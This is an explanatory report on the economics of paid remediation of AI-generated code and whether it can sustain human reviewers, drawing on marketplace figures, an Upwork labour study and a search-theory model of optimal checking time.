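# Can Paid Remediation of AI-Generated Code Sustain a Human Oversight Workforce?

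## What remediation work is and what an oversight workforce needs

Remediation of AI-generated code is paid work in which people repair, rewrite or secure software that an AI system wrote. Most people in the trade call it cleanup. Freelancers and small firms were advertising it by 2025, though much of it resembles older jobs. Programmers have long reviewed one another's code, and companies have long hired outsiders to fix failing software or look for security holes.

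AI systems now write a large part of new software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one mid-sized company for 28 months, during which the share of code changes with an AI author rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent. Somebody has to judge whether such code is safe to use, and the people who are able and employed to do so make up an oversight workforce. Keeping one costs money, and cleanup might be a source of it. If AI tools produce faulty code in bulk and customers pay experts to fix it, the market might keep those experts employed and their skills in use without anyone planning for it. Whether this is plausible depends on what customers are buying, which in turn depends on how software is made and who is paid at each stage.

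### How a change reaches users

Programmers keep the text of a program in a shared repository, or code base, and change it in small steps. GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, documents a common sequence. An author, who may be a person or an AI agent, opens a branch, a separate line of work where edits don't affect the main version. The author then submits a pull request, a proposal to add the edits to the main version, with a summary of what they change and what problem they solve. Automatic checks run, usually tests, which are small programs that feed the software known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Colleagues read the changed lines, ask questions and request corrections, and the author revises. After an approval, the author merges the change into the main version. Some teams configure the repository to block merges without approval. Finally, the company releases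 the new version to its servers or its customers' devices. Some teams release within minutes of a merge and others every few weeks.

The reading step is code review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of code review from a large sample of blog posts and forum threads, and treats it as the control point that determines whether a coding agent helps or harms a piece of software. Finding defects, meaning faults the owner would want fixed, is only one purpose of review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the result.

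At Google, a code change needs three kinds of approval, and one person often gives all three. An engineer confirms, by marking it "looks good to me", that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code base agrees that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language accepts its style. None of these approvals guarantees that the change is free of faults. Google accepts this because review is one of several layers of defence and can be useful without being perfect.

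Inside a company, salaries pay for nearly all of this work. The people who write code are mostly the same people who review it. When Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026, the median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. Because a developer's salary covers both tasks, reviews have no separate price, and no invoice shows how much review the company is getting. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and propose changes to, often depend on volunteers. Agarwal and colleagues report a concern in these projects that large numbers of poor AI-written contributions shift the work of checking onto the maintainers.

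Spending on software continues after release as maintenance. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), the final draft of an international standard, explains that this is partly because some problems get past every check before release and appear only when the software is in operation. Engineers call these problems escaped defects. Maintenance also covers improvements and adaptation to other systems, and it accounts for a major share of software's lifetime cost, whatever tool produced it.

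### Where vibe coding came from

Much AI-written software does not follow this path. In a February 2025 post on the social network X, Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, described a habit he called "vibe coding", in which one would "forget that the code even exists". He typed or spoke requests to an AI tool, accepted every change without reading it, and pasted any error message back in. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

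The idea soon spread beyond that limit. By March, Fortune's *Silicon Valley CEO says vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work* (2025) was presenting it as a way for people who cannot program to make apps and websites. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes the term from "agentic programming", in which professionals let AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. Many people now use "vibe coding" for both. The difference matters for oversight because professionals still review the code, while a vibe coder working alone may have no pull requests, tests or anyone else to check it.

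This also created the customers for cleanup. Someone who cannot read code can get a long way with an AI tool, but has few options once the tool starts to fail. Swatantra Sohni, who set up a website to match such people with experienced developers, described them as mostly product managers, salespeople and small business owners, many of them building prototypes. According to Slashdot's *The Software Engineers Paid To Fix Vibe Coded Messes*, a September 2025 digest of reporting by the technology outlet 404 Media, Sohni said the trouble comes in the last 10 to 20 percent of the work, when adding a feature breaks an existing one and the builder spends more and more on AI usage fees trying to get it back. Asking for random changes does little harm on a weekend project but is a poor plan for a product with paying users, so the builder may then look for a freelancer, who can easily be the first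 person to read the code.

### Four kinds of paid work

People get paid to examine or repair AI-written code under at least four arrangements. These require overlapping skills, and one person may work under all of them in a year, but they differ in who buys the work, when it happens and what it produces.

| Work | Who pays | When | What the payer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review inside a company | The employer, through salaries | Before a change is merged | A decision on one proposed change, usually with comments |
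| Freelance cleanup | The owner of a product that is broken or has become too hard to change | After the owner notices trouble | A product that works again |
| Security audit | An owner who wants assurance, for instance before a launch | At a time the owner chooses | A report of the vulnerabilities found |
| Triage and repair of reported vulnerabilities | The software's maker, or volunteers with their own time | After somebody reports a problem | A judgement on whether the report is real and urgent, then a corrected version |

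Hamid Siddiqi, who sells cleanup of AI-generated code on the freelance marketplace Fiverr, told 404 Media that he usually fixes inconsistent screen designs, slow code, mismatched branding, and features that work but feel clumsy. A client can see nearly all of these problems. Ulam Labs, an established software firm, offers to fix deeper ones, including missing tests and shaky architecture.

Understanding the code is often the hard part of remediation, as it was before AI. In *Cleaning up after AI rockstar developers*, Skinner (2026) writes as someone whom teams hire to rescue messy code bases, and sketches a programmer who inherits the work of a brilliant, departed colleague and takes a week to get it running on a laptop. AI can do part of this labour. Cawley (2026), in *This software team will charge you $10,000 a week to remove all*, reported on a three-man team that uses AI coding agents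 to trim bloated AI-written code from companies' internal applications. Spending on cleanup can therefore rise without a matching rise in employment.

A security audit is a commissioned search for vulnerabilities, the defects that an attacker can exploit. What the client buys is knowledge, and repair is a further purchase. The separation is easy to see in a small service such as Vibe to Valid's *Python Vibe Code Audit and Hardening*, where one engineer with 30 years' experience reads a client's AI-built application and writes a report that rates each finding by severity. The client may then pay for the fixes, or take the report to another developer. (Security is one of nine areas that this service examines, so it is broader than a security audit in the strict sense.)

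Triage starts with a vulnerability that a researcher, a customer or an automated scanner has reported, so someone else has already paid for the search. The people responsible for the software have to reproduce the vulnerability, decide whether it is real, rank it against other waiting work, write a fix and get it to users. Some reports turn out to be false alarms, and those take time too.

### Repairing a known fault and looking for an unknown one

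For example, suppose the owner of an online pottery shop, who has no programming background, has used an AI tool to build the checkout. It has two defects. The first is that the page crashes if a customer enters a discount code twice. The second is on the page that shows a completed order, whose web address ends in the order number, such as 1041. The software checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to them, so anyone with an account can change 1041 to 1040 and read a stranger's name, address and purchases.

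Customers complain about the crash within a day. The owner hires a freelancer, who reproduces it, finds the faulty lines, corrects them and shows that the discount code now works. The owner tries it and pays. The freelancer has done the agreed work, but the order page still shows one customer another's orders, because nobody asked the freelancer to look for that kind of flaw. A conscientious freelancer might notice it in passing, especially if the crash was in nearby code. But the fee covers only the crash, so time spent reading the order page is unpaid.

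The order page is an example of a subtle failure, one that passes tests, looks correct, and takes an understanding of the system to find. When the owner logs in and opens an order, the right order appears, so an automatic test that does the same thing will pass. To find the flaw, someone has to ask what the page should refuse to do, which nobody wrote down, and know how accounts and orders are connected in this shop. Professional teams have the same difficulty. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would also have damaged the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after the change had gone in.

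Buyer and seller can also both tell when a repair is finished, because the page stops crashing, but a search for faults has no such clear end. If an auditor finds nothing, the pottery seller cannot easily tell whether the shop is sound or the audit was careless.

There can be plenty of paid cleanup work while very little oversight takes place. But people who repair AI-written code for a living learn how it tends to fail, and could search for those failures if someone paid them to. Cleanup income might therefore support people capable of oversight even when it pays for no oversight directly. The case for relying on the market rests largely on that possibility.

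### Three conditions for a lasting workforce

An oversight workforce can last only if the work pays, the people doing it find the failures that matter, and newcomers replace the experts who leave. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

*Pay.* The search for unknown faults has to be funded well enough, directly or through related work, that able people choose it over other programming jobs. The total funding has to grow with the amount of code that needs judging, unless each person can cover more of it. This condition fails if owners pay only to have visible crashes fixed and the fixing leaves no time to look further. It also fails if the fees go to a handful of people running AI agents, or if experienced reviewers leave for better-paid work. Advertisements are weak evidence for or against this condition. A 404 Media reporter first came across the trade in a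 widely shared screenshot of profiles whose owners called themselves "vibe coding cleanup specialists", and could not confirm that any of them made an income from it.

*Detection.* Even a large, well-paid workforce could miss the defects it is there to catch. The basic measure is the detection rate, which is the share of existing defects that a reviewer finds, but the type of defect also matters. A reviewer who finds nine misaligned buttons but misses a defect in the order page has a detection rate of 90 percent, yet has missed the defect that matters most to the shop's customers. The condition fails if serious subtle failures reach users about as often as they would have without human review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 27 percent of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code at least half the time. Forty percent said it had become more common since AI-assisted authoring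 began, while 26 percent said it had become less common. These figures cover only the cases reviewers noticed, so they don't show how many were missed.

The work must also produce replacements for experts who retire, change jobs or move into management. Ordinary code review has traditionally provided some of this training. At Google, reviewers pass on what they know to authors, authors who become proficient in one part of the code base often become its owners, and owners go on to review other people's changes. This condition fails if companies stop hiring beginners or if beginners no longer learn much from the work. In the same survey, 62 percent of respondents agreed that their review exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. That is a sign of strain, but it is an impression reported by developers at one company, and people may be learning in other ways.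 A failure would be slow to show up in pay or detection rates, because the existing experts could go on doing good work for years after their successors had stopped training.

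## Demand for cleanup work, its pay and the skills it requires

Pay is the easiest of the three conditions to study because freelance marketplaces record what clients ask for and what they spend. On 2 September 2026, the Guardian published figures from three marketplaces that all pointed to fast growth in jobs fixing the output of AI systems. But much of that growth has little to do with software, and the figures cover requests more often than payments.

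### What the marketplaces counted

Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for jobs, counted listings with phrases such as "correct AI", "AI hallucination" and "AI error". It found 10,760 between August 2025 and June 2026, up 87 percent, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, a summary of the Guardian report. Upwork, a rival marketplace, had 70 percent more AI remediation jobs than a year earlier. On Fiverr, searches for "AI cleanup" services rose more than twentyfold between 2023 and 2026.

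The three figures aren't comparable. A listing is a request that may never lead to a hire. Upwork's figure is a growth rate without a total, so although it seems closer to paid work, it could describe a small amount of work growing quickly. A search doesn't commit anyone to hiring, and in 2023 there was much less AI output to clean up. Counting by keyword also misses some jobs and wrongly includes others. An owner who wants a broken checkout fixed may not mention that AI wrote it, while someone who complains of an "AI error" may have a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers.

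Graphic design was the most common category among the Freelancer.com listings, followed by video editing, proofreading and content writing. Software was not among the top four, so the 87 percent rise is very weak evidence about code. InternetUA's *Компанії наймають фрилансерів виправляти помилки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian article that also draws on the Guardian, is more relevant. It reports that jobs to fix AI-made work in software and web development have grown 8.3-fold since 2023, compared with 7.9-fold for images, video and other creative work. But it gives no platform or starting number for the software figure, so the rise could be from 50 jobs to 415 or from 5,000 to 41,500.

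Even at face value, 10,760 listings is not many, at about 32 a day worldwide across every kind of work. If a quarter of them concerned software, each of those led to a hire, and the average job took 20 hours, they would provide about 54,000 hours of work, or roughly 30 full-time jobs. These assumptions are guesses, and other marketplaces would add to the total. But the actual amount of work would have to be more than 300 times this estimate for the listings on this one site to support 10,000 people.

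Cleanup work also has to be weighed against the ordinary programming work that freelancers may be losing. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found in *Management Science* that within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, posts for the writing and coding jobs most open to automation fell 21 percent relative to less exposed jobs. The coding jobs included software, app and web development, according to the researchers' account for Imperial College London. The company behind Freelancer.com reported in *Humans Strike Back* (2025) that jobs in backend development, work on the part of a program that runs on servers, fell in the second quarter of 2025.

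Upwork's evidence is more encouraging. For *In-Demand Skills 2026*, Liu, Matsuda and Burlacu (2026) used freelancers' earnings from American clients during 2025, which are better evidence than job listings because they reflect work that clients paid for. Full-stack development (work on both the visible and the server side of an application) remained among the most sought-after skills. They also concluded that vibe coding had not replaced hiring freelancers for web design and development. Some of these clients may be paying freelancers to finish an AI prototype when they would once have paid for the whole application. If so, part of the growth in cleanup work replaces earlier development work, and it adds fewer hours than the growth rates suggest.

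*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. That category is much wider than cleanup because it includes clients who want someone to build AI features or make things with AI tools.

### Demand as a product of six factors

The hours of repair that people get paid for depend on six quantities multiplied together:

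human hours = changes shipped × share with a defect worth fixing × share of those defects found × share whose owner pays for repair × hours per repair × share of hours left to people

All the numbers below are invented, to show how the factors interact.

| Factor | Starting case | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Changes shipped in a year | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Share with a defect worth fixing | 5% | 2.5% |
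| Share of those defects found | 50% | 50% |
| Share whose owner pays for repair | 40% | 40% |
| Hours per repair | 6 | 6 |
| Share of hours left to people | 50% | 20% |
| **Human hours** | **30,000** | **18,000** |

In the starting case, 50,000 changes have a defect worth fixing. Somebody finds 25,000 of these defects, and owners pay to repair 10,000. The repairs take 60,000 hours of work. AI tools do half of it, and the other half is enough to employ about 17 people full time.

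In the later case, the volume of code has tripled, better models have halved the share of changes with a defect, and AI tools do 80 percent of the repair. Total repair work has grown by half, to 90,000 hours, but people do only 18,000 of them, enough for ten workers. Human employment falls in this example whenever AI does more than two thirds of the work. A marketplace could therefore accurately report strong growth in repair jobs while the human labour in them shrank.

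The fall in human hours could be smaller because some of the factors would probably move together. Cheaper repair should persuade more owners to pay for it. If the share who pay rose from 40 percent to about 67 percent, the later case would return to 30,000 human hours. AI reviewers might also find defects that now go unnoticed. But an owner who can repair a fault by typing a request to an AI tool may never hire anybody.

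The formula leaves out the time people spend reading code that turns out to be sound. This omission matters a great deal for oversight, where most of the cost is in looking for problems, but little for cleanup, because the client has usually noticed a problem already.

### How often AI-written code needs repair

The share of changes with a defect worth fixing is hard to measure. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is one of the largest comparisons of human and AI code. The researchers collected functions, the small named units from which programmers build software, from more than 34,000 open-source projects. They gave each function's written description to models from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which produced their own versions. This gave 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. The researchers then applied static analysers,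 programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it.

The AI versions had about half as many lines and half as much branching as the human ones. AI code tended to have simple, repeated faults, such as unused function inputs, while human code had more of the problems typical of software that people have edited for years. To test a newer model, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 600 of the tasks on which their analysers had found the most issues. It produced defects on roughly two thirds of them.

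That is far above the 5 percent in the invented example, but it can't simply replace that figure, because the researchers picked these tasks for their tendency to attract problems. The rate on ordinary work could be much lower. An unused input is also a defect that few owners would pay anyone to remove. Static analysers can also pass code that is tidy but wrong. They might well pass the pottery shop's order page, since its code may look normal to a program that has no information about whose orders are private.

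Tom's Hardware's *'Slopfix' software team charges $10,000 a week to delete AI-generated code bloat* (2026) reports that GitClear, a firm that analyses code changes, examined 623 million changes and found that duplicated blocks of code have become 81 percent more common since 2023. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without altering what it does, fell from 21 percent of changed lines in 2022 to under 4 percent in 2026. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, although it doesn't prove that they caused the change. Duplicated code often works at first, but it causes problems later, when a programmer corrects a mistake in one copy and leaves it in the others.

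Owners don't always pay to fix problems in AI-generated code. Improta and colleagues cite a large study of AI-written changes in real projects, in which a substantial share of the issues were never fixed. In other cases, a colleague makes the repairs. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reported a complaint by Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, that unreviewed AI output was being passed to coworkers. Their salaries cover the cleanup, but it takes time from other work, and the company may not notice that it is paying for it. Large firms can also spend the money on tools. According to Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Uber has built close to a dozen internal systems to deal with code from AI agents.

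### Advertised prices and actual earnings

Slopfix, the three-man team that Cawley described as trimming code with AI agents, advertises an unusually clear price for cleanup, $10,000 for one week. Before starting, the team and the client agree on a target, such as cutting 100,000 lines of code to 35,000 while everything keeps working. The client then pays in proportion to how much of the target the team reaches.

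If the team meets its target, each engineer's share is about $3,300 for the week, or $83 an hour for a 40-hour week. That has to cover AI usage fees, taxes and the time the team spends analysing prospective clients' code for free. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median annual wage in May 2024 at about $133,000 for software developers, $125,000 for information security analysts and $103,000 for software testers. A Slopfix engineer would need 40 fully paid weeks a year to gross what the median developer earned, and the developer's employer would usually add benefits. Whether the team sells that many weeks is unknown, so its asking price is weak evidence of what its engineers earn.

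Upwork's earnings figures cover broader groups than people who do cleanup. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reported that freelancers who use coding for at least a quarter of their work were earning 11 percent more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Demand for repetitive coding had dipped, but clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. Axios mentions no adjustment for inflation, so the real gain may be small. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40 percent more per hour than others. Upwork's research director, Kelly Monahan, says the people who gain from AI jobs typically already had experience in their field. Upwork makes its money from freelance hiring and has an interest in good news about it, but the pattern is plausible because a client with a complicated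 problem has reason to look for someone who has solved one before.

Greater competition among freelancers has the opposite effect. Wharton's research magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, describes a study in which demand for freelance software work held up fairly well after ChatGPT, but many more people began bidding for it. Established freelancers responded by shifting their bids from jobs worth over $1,000 toward cheaper ones. On Freelancer.com, the average project attracted 54 bids in 2025, up 8 percent from the year before.

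Clients may also misjudge how long a repair takes, though the best examples come from illustration. Todd Van Linda, an illustrator in Florida, turned down about $500 to repair 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book. The client expected each picture to take 15 minutes, which would have meant about $140 an hour. Another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck. At that pace, the children's book job would have paid $11 to $19 an hour, while Van Linda usually charges $65.

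Code cleanup has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because a client who can't read code knows even less about what is wrong with it. A fixed price puts the risk of a bad estimate on the freelancer, while an hourly rate puts it on the client, who may stop paying before the work is finished.

### What clients on Upwork now look for

A workforce that can find subtle failures needs clients who choose skilled workers over cheaper ones. The best evidence on whether freelance clients do this comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, they studied 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They began with all 201,857 profiles they could reach by searching the site in March 2026, and kept nearly everyone who had won a contract in 2022.

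They divided what a client can see into four groups:

- self-presentation, such as the freelancer's title, description and listed skills
- credentials, meaning education, past employment and portfolio
- reputation on Upwork, including ratings and written feedback
- the hourly rate on the profile

Everything except the rate counts as a signal of human capital, here meaning visible evidence of skill. Siddiq and Zhang used a language model to turn the text into numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then fitted a regression for each quarter to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win.

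To divide the credit among the groups, they fitted the regression 16 times, once for every possible combination of groups, and measured how much adding each group changed the prediction on average. This average is called a Shapley value. If adding ratings raises a freelancer's predicted contracts by about 10 percent on average, the Shapley value of ratings for that freelancer is about 0.1.

Finally, they compared trades that AI affects a lot with trades that it affects little. Each trade had an exposure score, taken from earlier research, for the share of its tasks that a language model alone could help people finish in half the time or less at equal quality. Translation had the highest score in the sample, 0.80, and Siddiq and Zhang rescaled the scores so that translation became 1. Their equation was

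value = a + b × exposure + c × after + θ × (exposure × after)

where "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 from then on. The number θ measures how much more the value changed in the most exposed trade than in a trade with no exposure. It measures an effect of AI only if the trades would otherwise have moved in parallel. They roughly did so before ChatGPT, apart from a small drift in the value of price.

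| Change in the most exposed trade, relative to an unexposed one | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand advantage of freelancers with strong signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand advantage of higher-priced freelancers | −3.2% (not statistically significant) | −7.9% |

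Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients in trades exposed to AI now give more weight to price and less to signs of skill. They call this commoditization, meaning that if AI makes workers' output more similar, clients have less reason to pay more for a better worker.

The fall in the contribution of skill signals is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so their total must also fall when demand for translators falls, as the researchers acknowledge. A profile's text also shows what trade someone is in. Some of the decline may therefore come from clients needing fewer translators, not from a change in how they choose among them. The rise in the contribution of price is stronger evidence because it happened while the total fell.

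The last two rows of the table are a more direct test of the idea. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong signals of skill won more contracts than those with weak ones, and higher-priced freelancers won more than cheaper ones. After its release, both advantages shrank more in exposed trades. But when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among trades 2,000 times, 35 percent of the shuffles produced a change in the skill advantage as large as the real one, and 17 percent did for the final year. Changes in both advantages as large as the real ones appeared in only 4.4 percent of shuffles for the whole period and 0.5 percent for the final year. The evidence is therefore stronger for the two changes together than for either one alone.

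The researchers had the profiles and prices only as they stood in March 2026, and they could not see job posts, cover letters or closed accounts. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* notes that they also cannot fully separate a change in how clients judge freelancers from a change in the kinds of jobs on offer.

The study's headline numbers are too large for coding work. Its linear model implies that the contribution of skill signals fell by about 3 percent in web development and software testing, which have exposure scores of 0.308 and 0.316. The implied fall is about 1 percent in information security (0.087) and about half a percent in back-end, full-stack and mobile development (0.053 each).

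Those scores may be too low because they measure only what a language model can do by itself, and a coding agent that runs programs and corrects its own errors can do far more. The study can't establish how strong the effect is for programmers.

### When the buyer cannot see the skill

Suppose the pottery seller from the previous section gets bids of $150 and $600 to fix the discount code. The cheaper freelancer will have an AI tool repair the crash. The other will do the same and then spend several hours reading the rest of the checkout, including the order page. The discount code works either way and the seller gives five stars, so neither the finished product nor the rating shows what the extra $450 would have bought.

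Buyers could make this mistake before AI, but the cheap freelancer can now handle more of the visible work, so buyers see fewer obvious failures that would put them off. If clients also give less weight to experience, as Siddiq and Zhang's results suggest for exposed trades, the careful freelancer has to either lower the price or cut the extra reading, and the reading is easier to cut because clients won't notice.

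Clients learn from bad experiences, which should help them choose better workers. Siddiq and Zhang cite a 2023 study by Kokkodis and Ransbotham, which found that clients in an online market first tried cheaper workers with weaker reputations, then moved to more reputable ones after jobs went badly. Cleanup clients have often already had a bad experience with an AI tool. But clients can learn this way only if they notice a failure and can connect it to the person who did the work. For example, if a flaw in a seller's code shows a customer a stranger's order, the customer may never report it, and if the seller discovers the leak a year later, they may not know whom to blame.

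A guarantee can make up for some of the missing knowledge. Slopfix offers a two-week warranty on anything that worked before the team started and then breaks. This protects a client against careless deletion, but it would not cover the order page, which was already leaking addresses and would continue to.

### The skills that cleanup requires

Job descriptions for code cleanup list fairly consistent tasks. PeoplePerHour's *"AI Slop" Is Creating New Freelance Work*, a guide from another freelance marketplace, gives clients a model brief for repairing an AI-built prototype. Under the brief, the freelancer must replace unstable parts, add tests, bring performance up to a target and document decisions for the client's own team. Slopfix starts each job by writing a screen-by-screen inventory of everything the application does, then uses it afterwards to check that nothing has broken. The team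 also leaves the client with safeguards against future bloat, such as an instruction file for AI agents and automatic checks on new code.

The last column of this table is a judgement about someone who has finished a programming course but never maintained a product for paying users.

| Task | What it requires | Could a newcomer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| List what the application does | Patience, and enough knowledge to run it | Yes |
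| Write tests | Knowing a testing tool and what the software should do | Yes for normal use, much less for what it should refuse to do |
| Direct AI coding agents | Clear instructions and a way to check the results | Yes for the instructions, only partly for the checking |
| Set up automatic checks | Familiarity with common tools | Mostly, with an existing setup to copy |
| Merge duplicated code | Seeing which differences between copies are deliberate | Only in small programs |
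| Replace unstable parts or speed up slow ones | Tracing a symptom to its cause across the system | Rarely |
| Estimate a job, or advise starting again | Having seen many such jobs succeed and fail | No |

Merging duplicate code is easy to get wrong, though it looks like one of the simpler tasks. Two blocks that calculate sales tax may be identical except for one line. That line could be a mistake, or one block could handle customers in another country. An AI agent can find the pair in seconds, but somebody still has to decide whether the difference is intentional, and the code may not contain the answer. Slopfix's engineers describe keeping their agents "on a very short leash", presumably for reasons like this.

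Estimating is the skill that protects a freelancer's income, as the $500 book illustrations suggest. It is hard to learn from an AI tool because freelancers learn it by misjudging a job and losing money on it. Slopfix can analyse a client's code before agreeing to a job, and turns the work down if it doesn't expect to make much difference. A beginner competing with 53 other bidders is less likely to have that choice.

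Testing is the most plausible way in for newcomers. Upwork (2025) reported that demand for quality assurance testers, who check software before its release, rose among American clients in November 2025. That figure compares new contracts in parts of two successive months, so the rise may have been temporary. Testing is also more exposed to AI than most programming, according to the scores that Siddiq and Zhang used. The tasks a newcomer can manage, such as listing features and writing tests for normal use, are probably among the easiest to hand to an agent. Companies may not keep hiring juniors for these tasks, even if juniors can do them.

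PeoplePerHour's model brief includes no request for the freelancer to look for faults the client doesn't know about. Clients don't list looking for such faults among their stated preferences either. In Upwork's surveys of business leaders, Liu and colleagues found that the most valued qualities included adaptability, quick learning, reliability and creative problem-solving, and 47 percent of leaders said they would pay extra for innovative independent workers.

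## How much checking a software owner has reason to pay for

Clients who don't ask anyone to look for hidden faults may be making a mistake, or the search may cost more than it would save them. Which is true depends on how often the code has a defect, how long a defect takes to find, and how much trouble it causes if it reaches users. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these quantities into a formula for how long to spend checking a piece of AI-written work.

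The formulas below come from one preprint by Lijo, an independent researcher. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the core of the mathematics in the 1940s and 1950s, beginning with work for the US Navy on how to search for a hidden target. Lijo applies it to AI output, and has tested that application only in a small experiment on AI reviewers.

### The value of one more minute

Suppose a reviewer looks steadily for a defect without knowing where it is. In Koopman's theory, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

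chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If k is 5, the reviewer has a 63 percent chance of finding the defect in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen. The later minutes help less because the defect has usually turned up already.

A share q of changes contain a defect. If the reviewer finds it, the repair takes R minutes. If it escapes, it costs c minutes of somebody's time later, perhaps in answering complaints, restoring data and making an emergency fix. The expected cost of a change in minutes is then

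V + q × (chance of finding it × R + chance of missing it × c)

Another minute of checking is worth buying if it saves more than a minute elsewhere. The next minute saves about

q × (c − R)/k × exp(−V/k)

This saving is largest at the start, when V is 0, and shrinks from there. If even the first minute saves less than it costs, the best policy is not to check at all. That is the case when the error rate q is below the threshold

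q0 = k/(c − R)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should carry on until the saving has shrunk to exactly one minute, which happens after

V = k × ln(q/q0)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 and an escaped defect costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, about 0.85 percent.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time per change | Share of defects found | Escaped defects per 1,000 changes |
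|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

The last column shows that, above the threshold, the same number of defects escape however good the AI model is, because the reviewer responds to a better model by spending less time checking. A low detection rate is therefore not always a sign of carelessness. At an error rate of 1 percent, a reviewer who spends exactly as long as the costs justify misses 85 percent of the defects.

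### How demand for checking can rise and then collapse

Suppose a company ships 1,000 changes, 10 percent of which have a defect. Checking them all takes 206 hours, at 12.3 minutes each. Its AI tools then improve, and it ships 3,000 changes. If the defect rate has fallen to 5 percent, the company has reason to buy 444 hours of checking, just over twice as much as before. If the rate has fallen to 1 percent, it should buy only 41 hours, a fifth of the original amount, and below 0.85 percent it should buy none. At that volume, the hours worth buying stay above 206 until the defect rate drops to about 1.9 percent, then fall quickly.

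About 8 defects reach users in the starting case and about 25 in both the 5 percent and 1 percent cases, because the number that escape per change stays the same while the number of changes triples. A company could therefore follow the formula while cutting its checking by four fifths and letting three times as many defects through.

In the example's starting case, reviewers spend 206 hours checking changes, nine tenths of which are sound, and about 15 hours repairing the problems they find. An owner has no reason to pay people to do this checking if an AI reviewer can do the same work for less.

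The formula also counts a minute of checking as one minute, which is too low if reviewers are overloaded and other work is waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) sets out a separate model with a similar threshold, which rises as reviewers' time becomes scarcer, so they accept more drafts without reading them. If a minute of checking counts as three, the threshold in Lijo's example rises to 2.5 percent. The company with 3,000 changes and a 5 percent error rate would then do 169 hours of checking instead of 444, less than it did before its output tripled.

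### Why subtle failures get less attention

A misaligned button takes seconds to find, while the flaw in the pottery shop's order page takes far longer. If a subtle failure takes 30 minutes to find on average, and the rest of the example stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.85 percent to 5.1 percent. If only one change in a hundred has such a failure, the loss from missing it would have to exceed 3,010 minutes, about 50 hours, to justify looking for it. An owner can therefore have good reason to pay for a quick look at every change but not for the kind of reading that would find the flaw in the order page.

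Making code easier to check helps more than making it slightly more accurate. If better tests or smaller changes cut the average search from 5 minutes to 2.5, a reviewer facing a 10 percent error rate needs 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and half as many defects escape. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly argues that in regulated firms, an AI tool that copies details out of documents pays for itself even when people review everything, because checking a detail costs much less than extracting it. In work that depends on judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so an AI tool doesn't pay for itself. Software contains both kinds of work, and subtle failures are mostly in the work that depends on judgement.

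### What the formulas assume

Lijo makes five assumptions:

- A change has at most one defect that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows Koopman's curve.
- Repairs don't introduce new faults.
- The reviewer knows the error rate and counts every later cost, whoever bears it.
- The reviewer sets a checking time in advance and reads the whole change.

The assumption that detection follows Koopman's curve is probably the least realistic one for code, because it implies that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any defect. But someone who doesn't realise that one customer's orders should be hidden from another could read the order page's code for hours and still approve it. Lijo found that with differently shaped curves, the best checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped defects changes as models improve. The next section covers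 measured detection rates, which are a better guide to what reviewers find.

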